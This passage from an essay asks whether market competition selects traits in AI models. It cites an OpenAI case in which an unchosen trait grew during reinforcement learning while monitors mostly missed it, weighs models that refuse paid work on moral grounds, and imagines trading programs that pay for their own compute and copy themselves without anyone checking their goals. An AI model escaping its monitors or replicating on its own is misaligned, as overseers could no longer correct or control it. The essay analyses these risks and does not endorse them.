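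OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so ethical doubt is only the more likely explanation. Still, the case fits poorly with the view that developers breed AI as farmers breed dogs. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI controlled which models were copied, but apparently nobody there had chosen this trait.

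### Earning money for someone else

The argument from wages assumes that an agent earns money, pays for its own computer and decides at what wage to be copied. Today's commercial AI systems do none of these things for themselves. Boudry and Friederich wrote in 2024 that people decided which systems to develop and release, and that GPT-4 had not produced GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Companies still run more copies of a model when customers will pay for them, but the companies keep the fees, so the model can't use them to buy a second computer or give to a hospital.

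AI agents handle other people's money. Affonso mentions that Perplexity's shopping assistant makes purchases, and cites a study by Allouah and colleagues in which AI agents chose between products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45 percent of its purchases, while GPT-5.1 chose it in 6 percent. An agent that owns nothing can therefore have a large effect on which companies prosper.

For now, the selection claim applies mainly to the people and companies that own AI. A designed mind need not want pay, as Yudkowsky told Burch in 1999, and competition among their models acts on other traits, such as price, skill and willingness to do what customers ask.

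Among today's models, the closest to Dora is one that turns down paid work on moral grounds. Suppose two equally good models each receive 1,000 requests a day, and one refuses 30 that the other accepts. Some of the disappointed customers may take all their business to the second model, and the first model's developer may then train it to refuse less. Boudry notes that people already complain that some chatbots are boringly cautious. But a bank may prefer a model that won't help its staff commit fraud. Competition could therefore weaken a model's scruples or reward them, and neither outcome requires the model to care about itself.

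An AI agent would come closer to Carla's position if it could keep part of its fees, rent its own servers and start new copies without asking anyone. An owner might allow this for convenience. For example, an investment firm could start 1,000 trading programs with slightly different settings, let each one pay for its computer out of its profits, and let any program with money left over copy itself. The firm could still switch them all off. But if it checked only whether the programs could pay their bills, and never examined the programs' goals, it would have left the market to determine which ones survived and multiplied.
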